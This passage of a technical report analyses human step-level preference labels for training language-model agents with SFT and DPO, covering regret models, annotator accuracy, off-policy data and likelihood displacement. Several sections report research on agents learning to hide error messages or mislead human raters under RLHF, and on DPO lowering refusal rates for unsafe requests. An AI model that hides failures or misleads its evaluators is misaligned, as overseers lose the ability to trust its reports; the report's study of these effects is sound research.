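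They compared the partial-return and regret models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who watched pairs of short clips of a delivery van in a grid of streets. The participants had learned what each event was worth in dollars and had driven the van themselves. A model given no information about the clips had a loss of 0.69, the partial-return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice each person made. The regret model described people's choices better than the partial-return model, but left most of the variation in them unexplained.

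The regret model also assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues point out that this will be less true where people have less expertise, and they chose a task in which bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best behaviour was hard to work out. Their participants had an advantage over Planorama's because they could see the whole map and the van moved as directed.

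Ranking two single steps, A and B, in the same decision context $x$ by advantage gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward. Their advantages are $Q(x,A) - V(x)$ and $Q(x,B) - V(x)$, so $V(x)$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Ranking them by immediate quality can still give a different order, because a polished plan can have a low expected reward.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, connected regret with DPO. In the kind of reinforcement learning that they used, which rewards a policy for keeping its options open, the best policy's log-probabilities are proportional to its advantages:

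$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training favours varied behaviour. Substituting this equation into the regret model gives a loss that depends only on the policy's probabilities, so developers can train the policy on preferences without learning a reward function first. DPO is the special case in which each segment is one step long, both segments start from the same state, and the loss includes a reference model.

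The result applies to step labels only if a label reflects what happens when an ideal policy continues from the step. People may instead judge the step by imagining how a different policy would continue.

### Who carries on after the step

Suppose Ana has to bring the right edition of a piece of music to rehearsal. Step A is to borrow the edition on display at the library, which is the right one 60% of the time. Step B is to ask the conductor which edition to bring and then borrow that one. B takes more work because Ana has to remember the answer, reach the library before it closes and find the right copy.

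An annotator who continued from B would succeed 90% of the time, but the agent succeeds only 30% of the time because it often loses the answer or reaches it too late.

| Step | If the annotator carries on | If the agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A: borrow the edition on display | 60% | 60% |
| B: ask the conductor first | 90% | 30% |

The annotator prefers B, which is the right choice for a competent person. But if training on that label moves the agent from always choosing A to always choosing B, its success rate falls from 60% to 30%. More labels won't fix this, because other competent annotators would choose B too.

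Rollouts by the current agent would favour A, but they may not reflect how well the agent will do after training. The annotators also judge Ana's later decisions, and training on those labels may improve them. If B needs three further decisions and each is right with probability $p$, the agent's 30% corresponds to $p \approx 0.67$. Once training raises $p$ above about 0.84, the chance of getting all three right exceeds A's 60%. B is then the better step for the agent as well, and the annotator's label was premature rather than wrong. Whether the label helps depends on how much the agent improves at those later decisions, and a small model might never improve enough.

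*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) separates the two things that go into such a choice. It models people as adding up the rewards in a stretch of behaviour and then adding a value for the state where it ends, which stands for what they expect to happen next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

In Ana's case, the annotator and the developer agree on the reward, because both want the right edition at rehearsal, but the annotator's $V$ is too high for this agent. A developer who treats every label as evidence about goals would mistake that overestimate for a preference for B.

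*SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for learning from preferences over segments, assumes that people understand what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating, and argues that they can learn this by watching segments and extrapolating. That is plausible for someone who watches many segments, and each of Gao and colleagues' annotators made thousands of decisions. But the agents they watched used GPT-4o's outputs, while the labels were used to train much smaller models. Any sense the annotators developed of what the agents could do may therefore not have applied to the models being trained.

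### How far people agree about steps

If people label the same step differently, at least one of them must be wrong about its value. Few projects measure such disagreement for agents. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the best figures, from three data scientists with more than ten years of experience each.

Language models first examined each step of an agent's run, then flagged and explained any error they found. The annotators checked these flags rather than looking for errors themselves. They marked each flag as correct, as pointing to the right step for the wrong reason, or as a false alarm. The runs came from simulated customer service in a shop and from data analysis. Each took 20 to 30 minutes to review. On 15 runs that all three annotators labelled, their agreement was about 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha.

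This figure is close to the kappa of 0.767 between Fan and colleagues' experts. It is probably better evidence of agreement on errors than of agreement on preferences. The annotators in *Counsel* only had to accept or reject a specific criticism, which is easier than ranking three plausible plans. They had also practised on sample runs and discussed their differences as a group beforehand. Fifteen runs is a small sample. Pisupati and colleagues also didn't have people review runs in which the models found nothing wrong, so the figure doesn't cover mistakes that every model missed.

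Even high agreement between people wouldn't show that they had picked the more helpful step. In Planorama, all the participants who compared the two plans for the rounding problem picked the one that gave a wrong answer. People's preferences also matched GPT-4o's on more than two thirds of the questions, much more often than either set of preferences matched the plans that helped people.

### When the annotator sees less, or more, than the agent

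An annotator can misjudge a step because they can't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang and colleagues (2024), analysed training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens. In their analysis, the agent may learn to make its results look better than they are, or it may waste effort showing people that it is doing well.

Annotators can approve a failed step because the agent hid the error. Suppose two versions of an agent that installs software both fail 20% of the time, but one shows its error messages and the other hides them. If annotators accept any step that shows no error, they will approve 80% of the first version's steps and 100% of the second's. Training on these labels would favour the version that hides its failures, even though the annotators labelled honestly.

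Around the same time, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, showed a related effect in practice. Training on human feedback could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. The paper studied finished answers, but people also judge plans and reflections mainly by reading them.

Planorama later tested reward models, most of which learn from preferences. All six were 7 to 15 points worse than chance at picking the plan that helped a GPT-4o agent. An agent trained to maximise the scores from such a model could produce plans that look better but work less well. However, the GPT-4o agent followed plans step by step, and a newer agent might respond differently to the same plans.

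The opposite problem arises when annotators see more than the agent. In *Counsel*, annotators could see the whole run when they reviewed each step, while the models that flagged errors saw only what had come before. The annotators rejected about a quarter of the flags as false alarms, but some of these flags may have been reasonable given what the models had seen. The extra information is useful for evaluating a finished run, but it can make the judgements misleading as training data.

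Suppose Ana wants somewhere quiet to study. The café is empty 70% of the time, and the annotator can see on the map whether it is empty now, but Ana can't. The annotator always correctly labels "go to the café" as better when it is empty and "go home" as better when it isn't. But the model has the same decision context for every label. If it fits these labels perfectly, DPO widens the margin between the two outputs to $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. At that margin, the implied probability of choosing the café is 70%, so the model has learned how often the café is empty.

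The agent hasn't learned to look for the answer. An annotator who knew only what Ana knew might have preferred a third option, such as calling the café first. Annotators who can already see the answer have little reason to prefer a step that looks for it, so their labels may discourage the agent from gathering evidence.

### Good plans that the agent doesn't follow

A plan that would work helps only if it affects the actions that follow. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that operate phones and computers. One agent wrote that it would tap a plus button but then issued a command to launch an app. Another wrote that it would swipe down but swiped up.

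The model's output has two parts, a stretch of reasoning $z$ that contains the plan, and an action $a$. Its probability is therefore a product:

$$\pi(z, a \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

A preference between two plans trains only the first factor. The second factor, which determines whether the agent does what it has just written, changes only through side effects on the shared weights. If an annotator rewards clear and sensible plans, the agent could therefore learn to write better plans but act much as before.

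After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct actions, a 9-billion-parameter agent followed its stated plan in 83.7% of the cases that Cai and colleagues could check by rule on one test. If each step of a ten-step task independently had that chance, the agent would follow its stated plan at every step in only 17% of runs.

Their training method looks for outputs in which the plan fits a reference action from the training data but the agent's own action doesn't. It stops the penalty for the failed action from also lowering the probability of the plan. It also pairs the reference action with the failed one, both following the same reasoning, and uses a loss similar to DPO's to train the agent to prefer the reference action. Consistency rose to 89.7%, and the agent completed 80 of 116 phone tasks, up from 70 (69.0%, up from 60.3%). On 369 desktop tasks, success rose from 40.9% to 44.2%.

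Another version was trained on action pairs without a prior check that the plan was right. It completed one more phone task than the original agent, but its consistency fell to 80.0%. Agreement between plan and action is evidently not the same as success. Cai and colleagues warn against rewarding agreement alone, because an agent can achieve it by writing a plan that justifies a wrong action.

This kind of gap can arise in more places in a generative agent, because its plans, reflections and actions come from separate calls to the model. A reflection affects later behaviour mainly if the program retrieves it and the model uses it. An annotator who approves a thoughtful reflection usually can't know whether either will happen. Labelling actions as well as plans should help if the annotator can see the plan each action is meant to carry out.

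### How much better instructions can do

Those who favour human step labels can answer that Planorama's participants were ordinary users with little guidance. Gao and colleagues told their annotators to judge competence, not social taste, and more specific criteria might direct attention to what matters. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) derives such criteria from people's comments on complete runs. Someone might comment that the agent shouldn't click a disabled button again. A language model connects each comment to the behaviour it describes, groups similar behaviours and writes a definition for each group.

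When Zhu and colleagues gave an agent these criteria as guidance, its performance on a set of text games improved by 20% on average. The criteria covered up to 88% of the points people raised about web agents, but only about 60% for agents in social conversations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the social tasks were too varied for a short list to cover. Criteria may therefore be least complete for the kind of agent that Gao and colleagues trained. Criteria also can't reveal a flaw that appears only in use, such as the failed search about the Auckland Aces.

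Instructions can also change what a label means. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people judge by partial return or by regret. Training people to use a standard worked well on the training task, but in a new task their choices no longer followed one of the two standards at all. The researchers suspect that applying that standard to the new task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, significant for some standards and settings but not others.

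Developers who want labels based on the agent's likely success should therefore ask annotators about it directly and train them on the actual environment. For the choice between A and B, "Which step gives this agent the best chance of bringing the right music?" is a better question than "Which step is better?" It helps only if annotators know how the agent behaves, which they could learn by guessing which step will succeed, watching the agent continue from each one several times, and comparing the results with their guesses. This requires rollouts for only a sample of decisions.

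The same sample would show whether the annotators are good enough at picking the better step. With 400 decisions, the standard error of their success rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60% would be easy to distinguish from chance. Each decision would still need enough rollouts to establish which step was better. A developer could then use human labels for the modules where people do well and rollouts for the others.

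Annotators who see only the context the model had when it chose a step can't judge that step using information the model lacked, such as whether a café has a free table. They can still prefer a step that finds out. But an agent that hides its own error messages can mislead them, because those messages would be missing from the context too. To catch this, someone has to check the environment itself at least some of the time and tell the annotators what they missed.

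## How much does human choice add to copying a stronger model?

Even annotators who judge well add little if their choices barely change what the model learns. In SimPref, annotators accepted one of GPT-4o's three candidates in about 96% of decisions, and SFT on the accepted outputs produced about nine tenths of the total gain. The small models may have learned people's judgement about which step is best, or they may have learned to write like GPT-4o, which they could have learned from any of the three candidates. Gao and colleagues don't try to separate these explanations, so the comparisons that follow are this report's own analysis of their published figures.

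### What people add to GPT-4o during a run

Annotators produced the human reference runs by controlling two or three agents in an event and judging GPT-4o's candidates as they did for the training data. Comparing these runs with GPT-4o's unaided runs gives a rough idea of what human choice adds when decisions are made. The last two columns average the scores of the three small models.

| Measure | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with people choosing | Small models, SFT | Small models, SFT+DPO |
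|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location adherence | 2.39 | 3.12 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| Temporal adherence | 2.94 | 3.07 | 2.66 | 2.63 |
| Role fulfilment | 2.81 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| Requirement consistency | 3.07 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| Interaction quality | 2.30 | 3.09 | 2.53 | 2.61 |
| Mean | 2.70 | 3.19 | 2.62 | 2.68 |

People's choices during a run raised GPT-4o's average by 0.49. The trained models ended up near GPT-4o's own average and well below the 3.19 average of the runs that people steered. Imitating GPT-4o would produce this result, but small models might fall short of 3.19 whatever labels they learned from.

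Interaction quality, by contrast, suggests that human choice does add something. After SFT, all three small models scored above GPT-4o on this measure, which pure copying wouldn't normally achieve. Annotators also intervened most in dialogue. Going by the pairing rules, they wrote their own line in about 12% of dialogue decisions, compared with 3% of action decisions and no reflections. But GPT-4o's score of 2.30 is unusually low for that model, and if it was partly due to chance, both the people and the small models would look better by comparison than they should.

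The models could not have learned all of the human advantage. An annotator who controls both a host and a guest knows what each of them knows, and can choose steps that fit together. The labels reflect that knowledge, which is missing from the decision contexts.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would finetune the same small models on the same decisions, but with a randomly chosen GPT-4o candidate in place of the one the annotator accepted. The gain from SFT then splits into two parts:

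$$S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{base}} = (S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}})$$

Here $S$ is a model's average score after each kind of training. The first bracket measures how much the model gains from imitating GPT-4o, including its output format, and the second measures how much it gains from human choice. The three small models averaged 2.02 before training and 2.62 after SFT. If training on randomly chosen candidates also raised their average to about 2.6, the annotators' choices would have added almost nothing at this stage.

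Training a third version on GPT-4o's own first choices would show whether people were needed to make the selection. Gao and colleagues already have the data for this, because they had GPT-4o rank its three candidates at every decision. People picked GPT-4o's first choice for 29% of importance scores, 31% of plans, 35% of lines of dialogue, 40% of actions, 47% of reflections and 51% of reflection questions. Weighted by the number of decisions in each module, the average is about 35%, just above the 33% expected by chance.

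The human-chosen dataset differs from GPT-4o's first choices in nearly two thirds of decisions. Annotators picking at random would also have matched GPT-4o a third of the time, so this difference doesn't show that the human choices were better. For importance scores, the match rate over some 11,000 decisions is too far below a third to be chance, so people must have disagreed with GPT-4o systematically. But better importance scores alone made little difference to the agents.

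How much should careful selection add? Suppose that the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution, and that an annotator's impression has a correlation of $r$ with true quality. The annotator then ranks two candidates correctly with probability $q$, and the chosen one of three beats a random one by an average of $G$ standard deviations:

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad G \approx 0.85\,r$$

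| Pairs ranked correctly | Average gain from choosing one of three |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0.11 standard deviations |
| 58% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.85 |

In Planorama, people picked the more helpful plan about 54% of the time, or perhaps 58% after allowing for measurement noise. Choosing with that accuracy would give only an eighth to a quarter of the gain from a perfect judge. The human-steered runs suggest that SimPref's annotators chose better than the people in Planorama, or that small gains accumulate over three simulated days.

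With only 10 test events, the extra training runs might not reveal a small difference. A more sensitive check would hold back the labelled decisions from a few training events, then measure how often each model gives the highest probability to the candidate that people accepted. A model that had learned only to write like GPT-4o should favour the accepted candidate little more than a third of the time, unless people's choices happened to match GPT-4o's habits.

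### Learning from corrected mistakes

DPO should depend more on human judgement than SFT does, because it also learns from what people rejected. The clearest human-labelled evidence outside SimPref comes from UI-TARS, the computer-using agent whose mistakes annotators found and corrected. Qin and colleagues used OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, to test the agent before and after DPO, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

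| Model | SFT | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| UI-TARS 72B | 18.8% | 22.7% |

The gains amount to about four tasks for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. A score near 20% on 369 tasks has a standard error of about two points, although comparing models on the same tasks is more precise. The smaller gain could easily be chance, and the larger one is some evidence of a real improvement. SFT had already used the corrections, so the extra gain is a rough measure of what the rejected actions add. A comparison with a model given the same amount of additional training on the corrections alone would measure this better.

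Qin and colleagues chose OSWorld for this comparison because DPO helped most there, and reported only the SFT version on their other benchmarks. The average gain from DPO across tasks is therefore probably smaller than the gain on OSWorld.

In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared where the two 7B versions fail, rather than how often they succeed. They grouped screens by their function in a task, so two different-looking checkout pages could count as one state, and counted the failures in each state. On three phone apps, the two versions failed in much the same states, with an average correlation of 0.91 between their rankings of states by number of failures. Failures were slightly less concentrated after DPO, with a Gini coefficient of 0.555 compared with 0.589, where 0 would mean an equal number in every state.

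The most visible change was in a maps app. The SFT version had particular trouble on the route page, where it misread the map or selected the wrong target. The DPO version had trouble on the page for entering a starting point, where it typed the wrong location. Across the three apps, DPO lowered the error rate more for choosing among visible options than for writing text, but the reduction for choices was only 1.5 percentage points. This difference makes sense because rejecting one button leaves few others to choose from, while there are still many wrong addresses left after rejecting one.

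People made the judgements used in this DPO training, but the evidence about its effects is limited. The overlap figures imply that the two versions each had two worst states in the maps app, one of them shared, so the reported shift is one state replacing another. Zhang and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion from a single pair of models.

### Contrasts that nobody judged

A developer with expert runs can also create preference pairs without asking anyone to compare outputs. At each step of an expert run, *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) has the model being trained, the student, generate four possible actions. A program discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action or can't be parsed. It then pairs the expert's action with the remaining one to which the student gives the highest probability, and labels the student's action as worse simply because it differs from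 the expert's.

They report that a 2B model's accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, rose from 57.1% with SFT to 90.9%. Most of this gain came before any preference training, from finetuning the model on the same decisions in several formats, for example with tools renamed, and on histories with an added mistake and its correction. This alone brought accuracy to 83.4%.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | τ-bench, 2B | τ-bench, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
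|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 18.0% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| SFT with varied formats and histories | 83.4% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 35.2% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

However, the preference stage supplied most of the improvement on τ-bench, where the agent handles a simulated shop customer over many turns, and on Mind2Web, which tests steps on websites. These results are better evidence than the headline result that learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected steps helps. This is especially true of τ-bench, where the score measures whether the agent completed the task.

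But the model also continues to imitate the expert during the preference stage, because the loss includes an SFT term. Chen and Yuille estimate that this term initially has about ten times the effect of the contrastive term. Without the SFT term, the 2B model scored 72.5% on StableToolBench, below the 83.4% it had reached without preference training. The contrastive term evidently helped only in combination with imitation, and some of the gain may come from imitating for longer.

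When two outputs differ in style as well as in the decision they express, DPO can widen the gap between them by learning the style. The varied formats address this problem, as does Chen and Yuille's choice to show both outputs of a pair in the same format. The problem also affects human labels. In UI-TARS, a person wrote the accepted thought and the model wrote the rejected one, so training could partly reward the person's way of writing.

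Treating every departure from the expert as a mistake is reasonable when a task has one right tool call. It would work badly for a social event, where a host might sensibly invite either of two neighbours first. A human annotator could recognise that both steps are good, but could not record a tie in SimPref's interface.

Another experiment shows that training on a contrast between runs can change behaviour a great deal without making answers more accurate. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, rather than a person, identify which rounds of a search agent's run the final answer depended on. A program removed or merged other rounds, and DPO then trained the agent to prefer the shortened run to the original. Five versions of this method cut the text per question from about 20,900 tokens to under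 5,000. Average accuracy was 48.4% before DPO and between 46.1% and 48.9% after it. Both runs in a pair ended with the same answer, so the labels trained the agent to be brief but did not directly train it to choose right answers.

### Rejecting mistakes the model wouldn't make

SimPref's pairs are off-policy data, because GPT-4o wrote nearly all the outputs and other models learned from them. The first problem is that a rejected output may be one the trained model would never produce.

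Suppose a small model, after SFT, still plans for the old rehearsal time in 20% of its attempts at Ana's afternoon. GPT-4o never made that mistake. Its rejected plan was to read until five, which has a probability of only 0.1% under the small model. Eliminating that plan would free at most 0.1 percentage points of probability for better plans, while eliminating the small model's own mistake would free 20. Training against one bad plan may also discourage similar ones, but a developer can't count on it to correct a different kind of mistake.

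SFT reduces this mismatch because it makes the small model more likely to produce GPT-4o's mistakes as well as its good outputs. Chen and Yuille avoid the problem by taking rejected actions from the student and replacing them as the student improves. On StableToolBench, sampling two to four possible actions worked better than sampling one, and sampling more added little. They conclude that the important thing is to find one plausible mistake at each step. Their experiments don't compare the student's mistakes with another model's, so how much harm the mismatch does is still unknown.

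The accepted output can also be too far from what the model would write. In a sixth version of the brevity experiment, a language model deleted rounds more freely and sometimes removed facts that later rounds still used. When Chen and colleagues applied DPO with these pairs to the model they had finetuned on the original runs, training diverged. They think the pairs pushed the model off distribution. When they used the same pairs on a model already finetuned on the shortened runs, training did not diverge, and average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. This supports Gao and colleagues' order of SFT on the accepted outputs before DPO.

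### How errors accumulate in unfamiliar situations

The second problem with off-policy data is that it lacks labels for some situations the trained model reaches. In SimPref, GPT-4o's proposals and people's choices determined which situations the labelled agents reached. A small model acting alone makes different mistakes, so it might tell half the guests the wrong date and then meet a guest who has heard the right one.

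Longer runs are more likely to contain an error. If errors are independent and the agent repairs none of them, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 36% of 50-step runs without an error. At 99%, it will complete 61%. Halving the error rate therefore helps a great deal, but only if the rate stays low after an error.

Consider the worst case, in which the agent never recovers from its first error because it hasn't learned what to do next. If $p$ is the chance of getting each step right, the expected number of steps it spends off course in a run of $T$ steps, counting the error itself, is

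$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - p^t\right)$$

An agent that is 98% reliable at each step but never recovers from an error would get about 19 of 50 steps wrong on average. If it recovered immediately from every error, the expected number would be $50 \times 0.02 = 1$. Most of the harm without recovery therefore comes from the steps after the first error, and more labels on steps before it would help little unless they made that error rarer.

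A developer can create some of these situations artificially. Chen and Yuille insert a wrong tool call and an error message into the history, followed by a thought that the call failed, and train the student to take the expert's next action. This needs no human labour, but the inserted errors are not the student's own. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method can't discover situations that only the student's behaviour would bring about.

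### Labelling the learner's own runs

The established remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A developer trains a learner on an expert's demonstrations, then lets the learner act. The expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the process.

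With plain imitation, total error can grow with the square of the length of a run, for example when the agent never recovers from a mistake. DAgger guarantees growth closer to linear if the learner can fit the expert's labels well and a single mistake doesn't ruin the rest of the run. It can't help an agent recover from a mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the only backup.

UI-TARS follows a similar cycle, in which people correct the current model's own runs. The correction for the step after a mistake is especially close to DAgger, because it trains the agent to act in a situation that its own mistake created. UI-TARS also keeps the mistaken action as a rejected output for DPO, so one human correction addresses both problems with off-policy data.

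Gao and colleagues could do the same with SimPref by running the trained Qwen or Llama agents in the training events and showing annotators three candidates from those models. Eight people labelled the original 28,011 decisions in four weeks, so at the same pace a new round of 3,500 decisions would take them half a week. Annotators would also see how the small agents behave, which would help them predict whether such an agent could carry out a plan. They would probably have to write more outputs themselves, since all three candidates from a weak model may be bad.

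### Offline and online training compared

Labelling new runs is one form of online training, in which data comes from the current model as it learns. Reinforcement learning is another, and it needs no human labels when a program can score the result. Chen and Yuille compared their offline method, Agentic-DPO, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts and rewards each relative to the group's average. On τ-bench, the 9B model reached 41.4% with Agentic-DPO and 40.0% with GRPO, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Compared with an SFT step, an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long and a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long.

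On StableToolBench, the offline method led by about five or six points at all three model sizes. Chen and Yuille explain that GRPO's four attempts were often all right or all wrong, which left no difference to learn from. Larger groups might have reduced this problem but would have needed more compute. *OffSeeker* (January 2026) also argues that research agents can perform well without online reinforcement learning.

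These results show that offline training can match one particular online method when expert runs cover the important situations, but not that online data is unnecessary. Chen and Yuille expect online data to help where an agent must explore far beyond what the expert did. Social events are probably such a case, because each agent's words change what the others do next. No program can check whether a coffee tasting went well, so online training in SimPref would need either more human judgements or rewards from language models like those that score the final test.

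## Does direct preference optimisation make the preferred step more likely?

DPO can train the wrong behaviour even from correct labels, because its loss depends on the gap between two outputs and not on how likely the accepted one becomes. With $\beta = 0.05$, for example, suppose that the log-probability of Ana's accepted plan falls from −20 to −22 and that of the library plan from −21 to −29. The margin is then

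$$0.05 \times (-22 + 20) - 0.05 \times (-29 + 21) = -0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30$$

The margin and the loss of 0.554 are the same as when the accepted plan rose to −18 and the library plan fell to −25. But the plan the annotator chose is now 7.4 times less likely than before training, whereas in the earlier case it became 7.4 times more likely.

Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the two plans lose must go to other outputs. It could go to the accepted plan in slightly different words, or to a plan that misses the rehearsal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the accepted one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

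How much a fall in probability matters also depends on the length of the output. There are so many ways to word Ana's plan that this exact text started with a probability of only about two in a billion, and a further fall may mean little. But an importance score is usually a single token, and if the probability of the right score falls from 60% to 30%, the agent gives that score half as often.

### Displacement with a single token

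Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen with a single training example and one-token answers, although earlier researchers had attributed it to long outputs, training with many examples at once or the limited capacity of models. They used prompts that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

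| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |

When the preferred and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to variants of the preferred answer. This shift is harmless in a conversation, but it could break an agent whose harness accepts only one format. When the two answers had similar meanings, much of the probability shifted to answers with the opposite meaning.

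The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ and produces a vector $h$ for the context, and the token's score, called its logit, is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves $h$ towards the accepted token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the token vectors stay fixed, as they do in SimPref because LoRA changes only the attention layers, each logit changes roughly in proportion to

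$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

The subtraction largely cancels whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, so a token can gain because it is unlike "Never", even if it is equally unlike "No".

Training on a preferred importance score can make that score much less likely. Suppose that the model gives Ana's rehearsal memory an 8 with probability 50%, a 9 with 30%, a 7 with 10% and a 2 with 10%, and the annotator prefers 8 to 9. In the simplest case, the vectors for the scores lie on a line, so that $W_z$ is the number $z$. The difference $8 - 9$ is −1, so training lowers each logit in proportion to its score, and low scores become more likely relative to high ones. Once the logit for 8 has gained 0.5 relative to the logit for 9, the probability of an 8 has dropped to 18% and that of a 2 has risen to 70%. The loss has improved only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.681 at $\beta = 0.05$,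 so training on this pair keeps moving the logits in the same direction.

These numbers are only an illustration, since real token vectors have thousands of dimensions. A second rejected candidate could also help. If it were a 7, the pair of 8 and 7 would push in the opposite direction from the first pair, and the two effects would cancel. If the annotator had preferred a 7 to both an 8 and a 9, the two effects would add up.

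### Which pairs cause it

For outputs of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^+$ be the sum of the context vectors $h$ that the model produces while reading the accepted output, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" trained three models on sets of 512 chat pairs with different CHES scores. The preferred outputs lost more probability when the scores were higher, and gained probability when the scores were lowest.

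Pal and colleagues had already proposed edit distance as a simpler indicator. It counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that they observed DPO can become less accurate on pairs with a small edit distance. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits them with showing that preferred outputs lose probability especially when the two texts are similar. But in Razin and colleagues' tests on chat data, edit distance didn't predict which pairs caused displacement.

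Step labels seem vulnerable to displacement because two importance scores may differ by only one token, and "go to the café" and "go to the library" by two or three. Given the result on edit distance, this similarity is a reason to measure displacement but not evidence that it occurs. The single-token experiments are probably a better guide to importance scores than those on chat answers, which are usually long and differ in many places.

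### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues also found that displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. They had each model generate two answers to each unsafe request, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected refusal, and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

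SimPref's candidates are often related in the same way, since GPT-4o may propose three sensible plans for getting Ana to rehearsal. Training against two of them could make all three less likely. Razin and colleagues don't think displacement is always harmful, because DPO has often improved general chat models, which suggests that it is mostly benign there.

They preferred to fix this by filtering the data with a version of the CHES score that adjusts for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates, as did keeping up to 15%, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Calculating the scores takes only one pass of the model over the data, but the filter discards most of the human labels. In SimPref, keeping 5% would leave about 2,900 pairs, and keeping 15% about 8,600. The filter would also tend to remove close choices between good candidates,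 where Gao and colleagues expect DPO to help most.

### Where later experiments found the probability

Researchers are still working on displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and similar methods, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to a loss that tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero.

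*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how DPO changed the log-probability of different responses when Pythia-410M, a small model, was trained on 5,000 pairs of chat responses. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for preferred responses, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones. It rose by 5.9 for the model's own most likely output, so the model had mainly become more confident in what it already tended to write.

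This effect, called squeezing, follows from how probabilities respond to a push against one token. If each logit can move freely, a step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $y^-$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_{y^-} \propto -(1 - \pi(y^-)), \qquad \Delta z_j \propto \pi(j) \text{ for every other token } j$$

The push against a rejected token raises the most likely of the other tokens most. The total upward push on the other tokens is $1 - \pi(y^-)$, so it is greatest when the rejected token was already improbable. Where the two outputs of a pair diverge, the push towards the accepted token cancels this upward push. After that point the rejected output has its own context, so nothing cancels it.

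SimPref combines these conditions in its longer outputs. GPT-4o wrote the rejected plans, so a small model may already find some of them improbable, and pushing them down further could make the model's most likely outputs even more likely. SFT on the accepted outputs reduces the mismatch but may not prevent squeezing. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, preferred responses still fell by 12.2 after an SFT stage modified to prevent it. But their models trained for five or six passes, compared with one in SimPref, so SimPref's models may have changed much less.

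### What researchers have measured in agents

Nobody seems to have published the probabilities of accepted agent steps before and after DPO. Gao and colleagues don't report them. DPO slightly raised their agents' average scores, so catastrophic displacement in every module is unlikely, but gains in one module could hide losses in another.

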